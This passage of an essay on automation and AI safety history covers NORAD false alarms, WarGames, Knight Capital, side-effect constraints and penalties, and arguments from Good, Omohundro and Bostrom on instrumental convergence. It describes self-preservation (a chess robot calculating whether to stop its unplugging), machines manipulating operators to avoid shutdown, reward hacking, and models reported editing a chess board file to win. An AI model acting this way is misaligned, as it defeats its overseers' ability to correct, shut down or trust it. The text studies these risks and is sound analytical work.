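The record supports much of this defence. Nobody launched a weapon, and in September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, likewise decided that a computer's warning of five American missiles was false. But the officers of June 1980 had advantages that people overseeing a machine often lack. They could compare the computer's output with separate evidence from the sensors, and the false numbers were too erratic to be convincing. The false attack of November 1979, by contrast, looked real. On 6 June 1980 the Strategic Air Command sent its crews out again, three days after learning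 that the system was showing missiles that did not exist. Its duty officers had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The command told them only afterwards to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first, under most conditions.

Other critics thought luck had played a part. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argued that the same errors could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

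In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that relied less on human checks. If nuclear explosions occurred and contact with the leadership was lost, a few people in a bunker could set off a largely automatic retaliation.

### *WarGames*

At the start of the film *WarGames* (1983), an officer refuses to turn his key during what seems to be a real order to launch nuclear missiles. His superiors treat such hesitation as a defect and remove the human check, giving control of the missiles to a computer known as WOPR, or Joshua. In *Which games not to play*, one of several essays from 2026 that applied the film to AI, Crick points out that nobody asks whether the officer's hesitation was good judgment.

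A teenager, David Lightman, connects by telephone to Joshua, which he thinks belongs to a games company, and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. Joshua plays to win. It sends its simulated attack to the real warning screens, so commanders prepare to retaliate against missiles that do not exist. It also starts working out the code to launch real missiles. Getting the code is an instrumental subgoal, a step towards winning that nobody told it to take.

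Joshua works as designed and without malice, but its designers gave a program that plays at war the power to wage one. The situation is similar to Wiener's example of a machine that learns nuclear strategy from a war game, though the film ends more hopefully. Lightman gets Joshua to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win, and it then reaches the same conclusion about nuclear war. This works only because Joshua's rules count mutual destruction as a failure to win, whereas under the badly written rules in Wiener's example, the machine would have found a winner and continued.

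President Reagan saw the film at Camp David and asked his advisers whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported back that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. According to Crick, the episode contributed to a 1984 directive on computer security. The directive dealt with keeping out intruders like the teenager in the film, not with how much a machine should control.

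### Parnas and the program nobody could test

In March 1983, three months before the film came out, Reagan had called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon became known as Star Wars. Its software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had succeeded.

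David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on programs for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined the panel advising on this software. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. He did not object to military research and avoided the politics of the project. Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the program.

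He began by explaining why software is less reliable than a bridge. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge only slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. In software, changing one digit can change everything the program does, so engineers can infer little about one case from a successful test of a similar one. They also can't test every case. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no settings has 2⁶⁰ possible states, or about 1.15 billion billion. At a million tests per second, checking them all would take about 36,500 years.

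Programmers cope with this by trial and error. They release a program once new faults turn up slowly enough, then fix it while it is in use. Parnas described programmers who flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam that had debugging notes on their walls. Software for military aircraft goes through ground tests and then flights that closely imitate battle, but faults still appear in combat.

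None of this would be possible for missile defence. Its first test under real conditions would be a nuclear war lasting roughly an hour. People would have little chance to intervene and none to correct the program. The designers would also have to guess at the enemy's missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. And the program would have to keep working while parts of its network were being destroyed, in combinations that nobody could predict.

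Parnas considered whether a mathematical proof could replace testing. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, but in 2009 researchers in Australia completed one for an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. His other objection has held up better. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do. If the specification is wrong, which is the problem of the misstated objective again, even a perfect proof will not reveal the error.

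Supporters of the project replied that Parnas had mistaken a difficult task for an impossible one. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, correctly objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. But Parnas's argument did not depend on such a law, because he was asking whether anyone could justifiably rely on this particular program before its first use.

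Charles Seitz, a computer scientist who had advised the project, debated Parnas in public, and Bowyer (2002) later turned the debate into teaching material on safety-critical software. Seitz proposed dividing the defence into groups of weapons that needed little coordination, so that engineers could write simpler programs and test each group separately. This was a stronger reply because it changed the system instead of promising better programmers. But engineers still could not know how the enemy would behave, and parts that pass their tests separately can fail together. The United States never built the full defence that Reagan had described, so neither argument was tested in a war.

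### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in some systems, meaning that they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. These systems have two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. *Tight coupling* means that the parts have little slack between them, so one failure quickly leads to the next and nobody can pause the process to think.

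Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. Its light in the control room went out because the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the operators thought it had actually closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also took a gauge reading to mean that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

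Each fault was minor, and the plant had a safeguard against most of them. The plant was complex because the faults could combine to give the operators a false picture. It was tightly coupled because the fuel kept producing heat while the operators tried to understand what was happening. A university is also complex, but it is not tightly coupled, because a timetable error can usually wait a few days.

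The theory implies that safety devices can themselves cause failures, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. At NORAD, the false missile counts travelled in messages meant to check the lines. Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict procedures and central control, and that an organisation cannot fully provide both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but could tolerate and improve other systems, such as air travel.

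Researchers at Berkeley who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers disagreed with Perrow. They argued that constant training and a willingness to report mistakes could make even complex, tightly coupled systems very safe. The NORAD alarms partly support both sides, since the safeguards worked but the alarms continued. Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and agreed more with Perrow. But Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it easy to find both in a system after it has failed.

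### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a program that nobody had meant to run. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, reconstructs what happened.

Knight's router divided each customer's order into smaller orders for the market. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought and stopped when it reached the customer's total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software, so Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop. They did not test whether it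 still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg but reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg. It kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

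In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders. The SEC counted 4 million completed trades, an average of almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning them. The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute.

People at Knight had signs of trouble well before they stopped it. From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit did not block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

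Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg then started on those servers as well.

Wiener had warned that a machine might finish acting before people understood it. Knight's router came close to doing that, though it learned nothing and had no real intelligence. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Perrow's theory fits how a forgotten function, a moved counter and a reused switch combined, but it fits less well with the SEC's finding that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Nobody would have needed to foresee that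 combination to put an automatic limit on the firm's total position, and federal rules already required Knight to have one.

Knight had also received a smaller warning in October 2011. It left test data in a system after a weekend exercise, and on Monday morning the system used the data to quote prices in the real market. The mistake cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not broadly review whether its other systems could send out bad orders for other reasons.

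## Weld and Etzioni's 1994 call for software agents that do no harm

In the early 1990s, Daniel Weld, Oren Etzioni and other computer scientists at the University of Washington were building programs they called *softbots*, short for software robots. Unlike Knight Capital's router, which only repeated steps that a programmer had written years earlier, softbots worked out their own steps. A user gave the softbot a goal, and it chose a series of Unix commands to achieve it and ran them on the user's real files. The group had a working softbot by 1992 and soon extended it to the internet.

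In *The First Law of Robotics*, a conference paper subtitled "a call to arms", Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. In one of their two examples, a construction robot mends a pothole but leaves its steamroller, spilled oil and lumps of tar among the traffic. In the other, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without copying them to tape. The second example was imaginary, since softbots were research prototypes, but by April 2026 *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) could cite real agents that had destroyed irreplaceable personal documents.

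### How a planner loses a file

The 1994 paper deals with *classical planners*, programs that search for a series of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. The initial state is a list of facts about the world. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The action leaves all other facts unchanged.

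Suppose a disk is 93 per cent full. One file on it, paper.tex, takes up 5 per cent of the disk, and its owner has no other copy. The planner's goal is to get the disk below 90 per cent full. It can delete a file, which frees the space the file used, or copy a file to tape. Both actions require that the file exist.

The planner tries deleting paper.tex. The file exists, so the action is possible. Afterwards the list of facts shows no paper.tex and a disk at 88 per cent. The planner checks this list against the goal, finds the goal met, and returns a one-step plan. Copying the file to tape before deleting it would also meet the goal, but that takes two steps, and nothing in the goal favours it.

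The planner had the loss of the file in its list of facts, but checked only the fact that the goal mentioned. The user could have added "and keep paper.tex" to the order, but he would have had to do the same for every other valuable file, each time he gave an order.

### "Dont-disturb"

Weld and Etzioni proposed that users state such conditions once, separately from any goal, and that the planner check every new action against them. Under their stronger constraint, *dont-disturb*, anything that satisfied a given condition when the agent received its order must still satisfy it after every step of the plan.

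A dont-disturb constraint does not require the agent to repair what was already wrong. If a user requires that nobody else be able to read his files, and others can already read one of them, the agent may leave that file alone but must not expose any more. Dont-disturb constraints therefore cannot contradict one another, since a plan that changes nothing satisfies them all.

For the disk, Weld and Etzioni suggested the condition that every file either has a copy on tape or still exists. Deleting paper.tex would break it. When a planner finds a conflict like this, it has four possible responses:

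- It can *disavow* the problem if the supposed damage was there from the start, for example if paper.tex had never existed.
- It can *confront* the problem if the action does damage only in some circumstances, by making sure those circumstances do not arise. If a command empties only the temporary folder, the agent can move paper.tex out of that folder first.
- It can *evade* the problem by adding a step that keeps the condition true in another way.
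- Otherwise it must *refuse* to add the action, and look for a different route to the goal.

Here paper.tex does exist, and the delete command always deletes, so the planner can only evade or refuse. If it has a tape drive, it can copy paper.tex to tape and then delete it, which brings the disk down to 88 per cent and loses nothing. Without a tape drive, it must refuse to delete paper.tex, but it may find another file already copied to tape and delete that instead. If it finds no safe plan, it refuses the user's order, because a dont-disturb constraint takes priority over any goal.

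Each check is quick, but the constraint can rule out all the short plans. The planner may then search much longer for a safe plan, or never stop.

### "Restore"

Some conditions need to hold only when the agent has finished. For example, an agent may have to decompress old mail files to search them, and their owner will not mind as long as it compresses them again afterwards. Under the weaker constraint, *restore*, anything that satisfied the condition at the start must satisfy it again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. If the agent cannot both carry out an order and restore the condition, it carries out the order.

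The planner first finds a plan for the goal without any tidiness constraints. It then goes through the plan's effects, adds a clean-up goal for each condition they break, and tries to extend the plan to meet these goals. If it cannot meet one, it drops that goal and tries the next.

If the user had put the tape condition under restore, the planner would start with its plan to delete paper.tex, find that this would leave no copy anywhere, and insert a copying step before the deletion. With a working tape drive, both constraints therefore produce the same plan. Without a working drive, the planner drops the clean-up goal and deletes the file. It may do so even if another file already had a copy on tape and would have freed as much space, because the planner does not reconsider its original plan when clean-up fails.

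Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this flaw but thought fixing it could force the planner to search every possible plan. They had not encountered the problem in the cases they studied, since most actions on a computer are easy to reverse. But deleting a file without a backup is not easy to reverse, so a user who chose the wrong constraint could still lose the file.

### Asimov's laws

The paper took its title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey three laws. The first law forbids them to injure people or, through inaction, let people come to harm. The second requires them to follow human orders unless this would break the first law. The third requires them to protect themselves unless this would break either of the other two.

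Weld and Etzioni mainly borrowed Asimov's ranking of safety above obedience. They had no equivalent of the Third Law, and they did not try to define harm to a human being. Asimov could leave "harm" undefined because his fictional robots understood the word, but someone has to translate it into facts about files and tape for a planner.

Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* retells "Runaround" (1942), the story that introduced the laws. A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch selenium from a place where gas threatens to damage it. As it gets close, it retreats to protect itself. Once the danger recedes, it turns back to obey the order, so it ends up circling. The laws as written rank obedience above self-preservation, but in the story their relative strength varies with the situation. Weld and Etzioni's planner could not get stuck in this way, because a plan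 either breaks a dont-disturb constraint or does not. But such a strict ranking also means that a constraint protecting one trivial file overrides even the most urgent order.

The First Law's clause about inaction was harder to apply to software. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that an agent would stop users from deleting their own files or tidy up after them. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. Because an agent lacks information about what people are trying to do, it might clear away work that someone was still using. It might also fail to carry out its orders because it spent all its time looking for dangers to prevent. Jack Williamson had made a similar point in his 1947 story about machines that guard people from harm by running their lives.

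### Who writes the list?

Both constraints protect only what someone has thought to specify. The tape condition protects paper.tex, but not a program that stops working because the agent has moved a file to tape. A constraint also fails if the planner's description of an action omits the harmful effect. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about the initial state, that its actions had fully predictable effects, and that nobody else was changing anything, none of which is safe to assume on a shared computer network. They listed removing these assumptions as the most important open problem.

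Weld and Etzioni also doubted that their constraints were the right way to represent harm. Users have different ideas of what counts as harm, and some damage is a legitimate part of the job. They observed that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and that the question is how many. Giving every possible outcome a numerical score could express such trade-offs, but the planner might then have to compare all the plans to find the best. They chose a cruder language that a computer of the time could handle, and presented it as an illustration of the problem rather than a solution.

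Researchers in their own field were slow to answer their call to arms. Pynadath and Tambe (2001) responded directly seven years later in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*. But in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) still described incomplete goals as an overlooked topic in classical planning. They suggested that this was because people usually design planning problems by hand for one task, and often leave out the symbols needed even to represent a side effect. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, by Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), presented faster ways to find plans that keep a forbidden condition false throughout, which is close to what dont-disturb requires.

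### Penalties for changing too much

Machine learning researchers tried to do without the list. Their interest grew after a 2016 paper named side effects as one of five practical problems in AI safety. They worked mainly on *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. They proposed subtracting a penalty for any large change to the world:

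total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The deviation measures how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The number β sets how heavily the agent is penalised for that deviation. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explained in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* why they preferred a penalty to a ban. A robot can easily walk round a vase, so a modest penalty is enough to stop it from breaking the vase. It has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty, whereas a ban on irreversible changes would forbid the omelette whatever the reward.

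Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of access to possible states of the world, compared with the baseline. Suppose there are 100 states, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. If pushing a box into a corner makes 60 of them permanently unreachable, the deviation is 0.6. If pushing it sideways rules out only 10, the deviation is 0.1, so the agent has a reason to push it sideways. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so breaking one vase incurred the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred.

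Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related measure, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent extra objectives that it does not pursue. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each one after taking the action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between these estimates, divided by the sum of the estimates for doing nothing and multiplied by a chosen number, λ.

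In the disk example, an agent with three extra objectives might score 10, 6 and 4 on them if it did nothing. If deleting paper.tex changed these scores to 10, 1 and 5, the differences would be 0, 5 and 1, which add up to 6, or 30 per cent of the original total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the agent's reward would fall by about 0.2. Copying the file to tape first would leave the scores almost unchanged, so the agent would usually do better to make the copy.

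The extra objectives do not have to include what the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid worlds. They argued that an action such as breaking expensive equipment, which spoils many unrelated objectives, probably spoils the intended one too.

Turner and colleagues counted gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would have lost, so a penalty only for losses would not discourage it. In tests of this and four other side effects, the full version of their method passed all five, an ordinary learning agent failed three, and another method, relative reachability, failed two, including the off-switch test. They expected relative reachability to pass as well if it adopted their baseline and counted gains. The tests were tiny, with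 agents that could only move around a grid or stand still.

### Why the penalties fall short

Every choice of baseline causes some odd behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to stop people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. One agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

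Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the reason to put the vase back, but it also removes some good reasons to tidy up. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind may then blow over a vase inside. The robot receives the whole penalty for this when it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing the door afterwards. Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline, because a car on a motorway would crash if its driver did nothing.

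A penalty also leaves the problem of defining harm unsolved. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. To prevent this, someone has to list which changes are bad, and the penalty was supposed to make that list unnecessary.

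The size of the penalty is also hard to set. The agent does damage if the penalty is too small and does nothing if it is too large. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with a penalty weight λ above 1 never reached its goal. Designers can start with a large penalty and reduce it until the agent begins to work, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a single reduction may be enough to make an agent that did nothing useful start acting unsafely.

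Exact relative reachability is also impractical outside toy worlds, because it compares every possible state with every other. If an agent can keep or delete each of 30 files on a disk, the disk has 2³⁰ possible states, or about a billion. That makes 2⁶⁰ pairs, the same as the number of states in David Parnas's example of a program too large to test. Attainable utility preservation avoids this comparison and is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on it.

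Etzioni still favoured firm limits in August 2026, when he argued in the GeekWire essay *Murphy's Law of AI* that developers should restrict what an agent can touch instead of trying to perfect its goals. He compared such limits to a circuit breaker, which cuts the power whatever caused the surge. The 1994 planner had checked its own plans, but he now wanted separate software to enforce limits set in advance. A user who names the one folder an agent may change does not have to list everything valuable in the others. But an agent whose job is to free disk space needs permission to delete something, and a limit on folders does not distinguish irreplaceable files in the permitted folder from the rest.

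## From Good and Minsky to Omohundro and Bostrom: why almost any goal rewards gaining power

Weld and Etzioni's softbot deletes a document because it has orders to free the space the document takes up. An agent could also do harm by pursuing instrumental subgoals, which are things that help it reach its main goal, such as more computers, more money or protection against being switched off. This argument took about sixty years to develop. Alan Turing and the British statistician I. J. Good predicted that capable machines might take control, but said little about why they would. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued that machines would seek power because it helps with almost any objective.

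### Turing and Good on machines that take control

In his 1951 lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing predicted that machines would soon leave people behind, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He expected them to take control in the way Samuel Butler had described in *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk the same year, he said that people would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing based his prediction on the machines' abilities and never explained why control would be useful to them.

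Good worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. In a 1959 passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that a machine good enough to design an even better machine would set off an "explosion", after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

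His better-known paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

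This condition requires the machine to know how people could control it and to be willing to tell them. An ultraintelligent machine would probably know, since working out how to control a machine is an intellectual activity like any other. But its intelligence would not guarantee that it was willing to tell them, and Good did not explain how to build a docile machine.

In 1970 Good explained why people could not rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. It could then replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed. It would not need force until near the end, when it might have those opponents imprisoned or executed. Good advised people to watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians. He assumed, without explaining why, that the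 machine would have some reason to stay on.

### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, usually gets credit for an example of why a machine might seek power. An AI has the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. More computing power would help, so it takes over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. All the harm comes from how the machine pursues an otherwise harmless goal.

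Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* attributes the example to Minsky, but *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an Alignment Forum entry, says only that it "possibly originates" with him. Minsky (1984) certainly discussed the general danger, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a story about people who experience computer networks as a world of magic. He predicted that people would stop writing step-by-step programs. Instead, they would express their intentions in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code, much as the coding assistants of the 2020s do.

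Minsky saw several risks in this. He thought that people's wishes were mixed and partly hidden from them, even though people like to think that they know what they want and merely cannot express it. He also considered it dangerous to give a servant, human or machine, much choice of methods, because more methods allow more accidents and the master may find out too late that the servant misunderstood him. The ultimate risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more powerful, since "the slightest accident of careless design," he wrote, could lead them to put their goals ahead of people's.

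Minsky's examples do not all fit his argument. He describes the Mailman, the villain of *True Names*, as a machine with motives of its own. In Vinge's story, the Mailman is a government program for protecting computer systems, left running after its project ended. It takes over the network to protect it from everyone, including its owners, and the character who works this out remarks that it was only doing what it had been designed to do. Vinge's explanation is closer than Minsky's to Omohundro's later argument.

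On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

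So an AI can help settle the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the Earth, and Minsky's example fails as a forecast about every machine that tries. The proof is weaker evidence about the reasoning behind the example. Minsky's machine works alone toward a single objective, needs more computers than it has, and can get them without asking. Alpöge guided Claude's search, beginning in a simpler mathematical setting, and according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The computers they had were evidently sufficient.

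### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in November 2007 and published in 2008, turned such examples into a general argument. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He usually illustrated this with a robot whose only objective is to play good chess.

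The first drive is towards self-improvement. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) pointed out that a system which makes its own software more efficient will perform better from then on. A bad change would do lasting damage, so the system would study itself closely before altering anything. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent self-modification by locking the system out of its own code, because a capable system would treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing its code, it could build a second program and make the changes there. "There are a million ways to get around constraints", he said. The planner in Weld and Etzioni's paper could not get around its constraints, because checking them was part of how it planned.

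Omohundro also expected systems to become more *rational* in the economic sense. A rational agent has a *utility function*, which scores every outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. An action's expected score is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability.

An agent with inconsistent preferences can give up resources and get nothing in return. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose this person lives in Memphis and will pay a dollar for each move to a city he prefers. He pays to move to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and ends up where he started with three dollars less. Omohundro argued that a system able to examine itself would find and remove such weaknesses, even if nobody was exploiting them yet.

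A system would also protect its utility function. If someone added checkers to the chess robot's objective, the robot would play less chess, so the change would be a loss by its present objective. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For example, a system might add revenge to its objectives and let its rivals see this, to deter them from attacking.

It would also protect the way it measures success. A chess robot might store its number of wins in computer memory. If its objective is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, an extreme form of reward hacking. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the objective in terms of real games. That is harder than he made it sound, because a machine learns about real games only through its own sensors and records, which it may be able to alter.

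The drive towards self-protection attracted the most argument. Suppose the robot scores one point for each win. It would win 1,000 more games if it stayed on, but only 10 if its owner unplugged it tonight. If it tries to stop the owner, it has a one in five chance of succeeding, and if it fails it still gets its 10 wins. The expected score for trying is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 10 = 208, against 10 for doing nothing, so the robot tries. It has no fear of death, and its survival counts in the calculation only as a way to win more games.

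The designers could counteract the drive in this example by subtracting 500 points for interfering with the plug. Trying to interfere would then score −292, so the robot would leave the plug alone. But the designers would have to think of this beforehand, and the penalty would not stop the robot from persuading a visitor to guard the socket.

Finally, systems would seek resources and use them efficiently. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, Omohundro wrote that the robot would seek computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, which would give it reasons to break into computers and rob banks. Efficiency could be beneficial, because the robot would also have reason to find better algorithms and waste less energy. But overall he expected it to behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He recommended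 giving machines cooperative objectives and backing these with laws and enforcement, as societies do for people.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complained that very smart people still argued loudly against an idea his nine-year-old nephew could explain to his friends. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) reasonably objected that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches. Unplugging is not a chess move, so such a program cannot plan to prevent it, however powerful its computer.

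This is right about ordinary chess programs, but it does not apply to an agent that can do more than move pieces. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked language models to beat a strong chess engine and let them type commands on the computer that ran the game. Some edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces.

### Bostrom's paperclips

In "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than people, whose top goal was to make paperclips. Like the order given to Goethe's broom, the goal has no stopping point, so the machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

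Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the reasoning behind such examples as two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The argument from there to danger has five steps:

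1. A very intelligent agent could have a final goal that takes no account of people.
2. Some things, such as staying in operation and having more resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals.
3. The more intelligent the agent, the more likely it is to recognise this and act on it.
4. People may threaten the agent or its goal, and they and their property are made of materials it could use.
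5. In many situations, therefore, the agent would have a reason to act against people, even if its goal has nothing to do with them.

The orthogonality thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. If the definition included wisdom or moral understanding, a highly intelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips might be impossible. But a machine without those qualities would be no less dangerous, since it would still be very good at achieving its goal. Bostrom claims only that high intelligence can be combined with such a goal. He adds that an AI with a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values.

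He names five intermediate goals and qualifies each. *Self-preservation* helps an agent whose goal lies in the future, because it must still exist to work towards that goal. However, a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. *Goal-content integrity*, or keeping its final goal unchanged, would matter more, since a copy with a different goal would be no use to it. *Cognitive enhancement* improves an agent's decisions, but an agent with reliable expert advisers might do without it. *Technological perfection* is worth seeking only where the benefits of a better method justify the effort of developing it. *Resource acquisition* may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily or has rivals as strong as itself.

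Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file them.

An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly. A second count would make it 99.99 per cent sure, and a third surer still. Each count adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has no penalty for using resources, even a tiny gain is better than stopping, so it keeps acquiring resources for more counts. A penalty would solve this, as long as it covered every resource the agent might take. Penalties for side effects have much the same problem.

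According to Bostrom, good behaviour that serves some other goal is not a reliable sign of safety. An agent may cooperate with people because cooperation is currently the best way to calculate more digits of pi. If destroying people would ever produce more digits, its behaviour would change at once.

### How far the argument goes

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed Omohundro's paper as one of five case studies. They split his thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives he described, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They judged the weak claim nearly certain, because each change Omohundro describes would help the AI achieve its original goal. They found that the strong claim needed extra assumptions, for which he had given little evidence.

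They used human beings as a test. If an AI could have any human motive, people should show the same drives, yet many avoid improving themselves or reject powerful careers. They also doubted that every AI would turn itself into the kind of rational agent economists describe. Such an agent sacrifices everything its utility function leaves out, so an AI that did not fully understand its own goals might decide the change was too risky. The man who circles between Memphis, Chicago and New York loses money in theory, but real people with inconsistent preferences usually notice before they have lost much.

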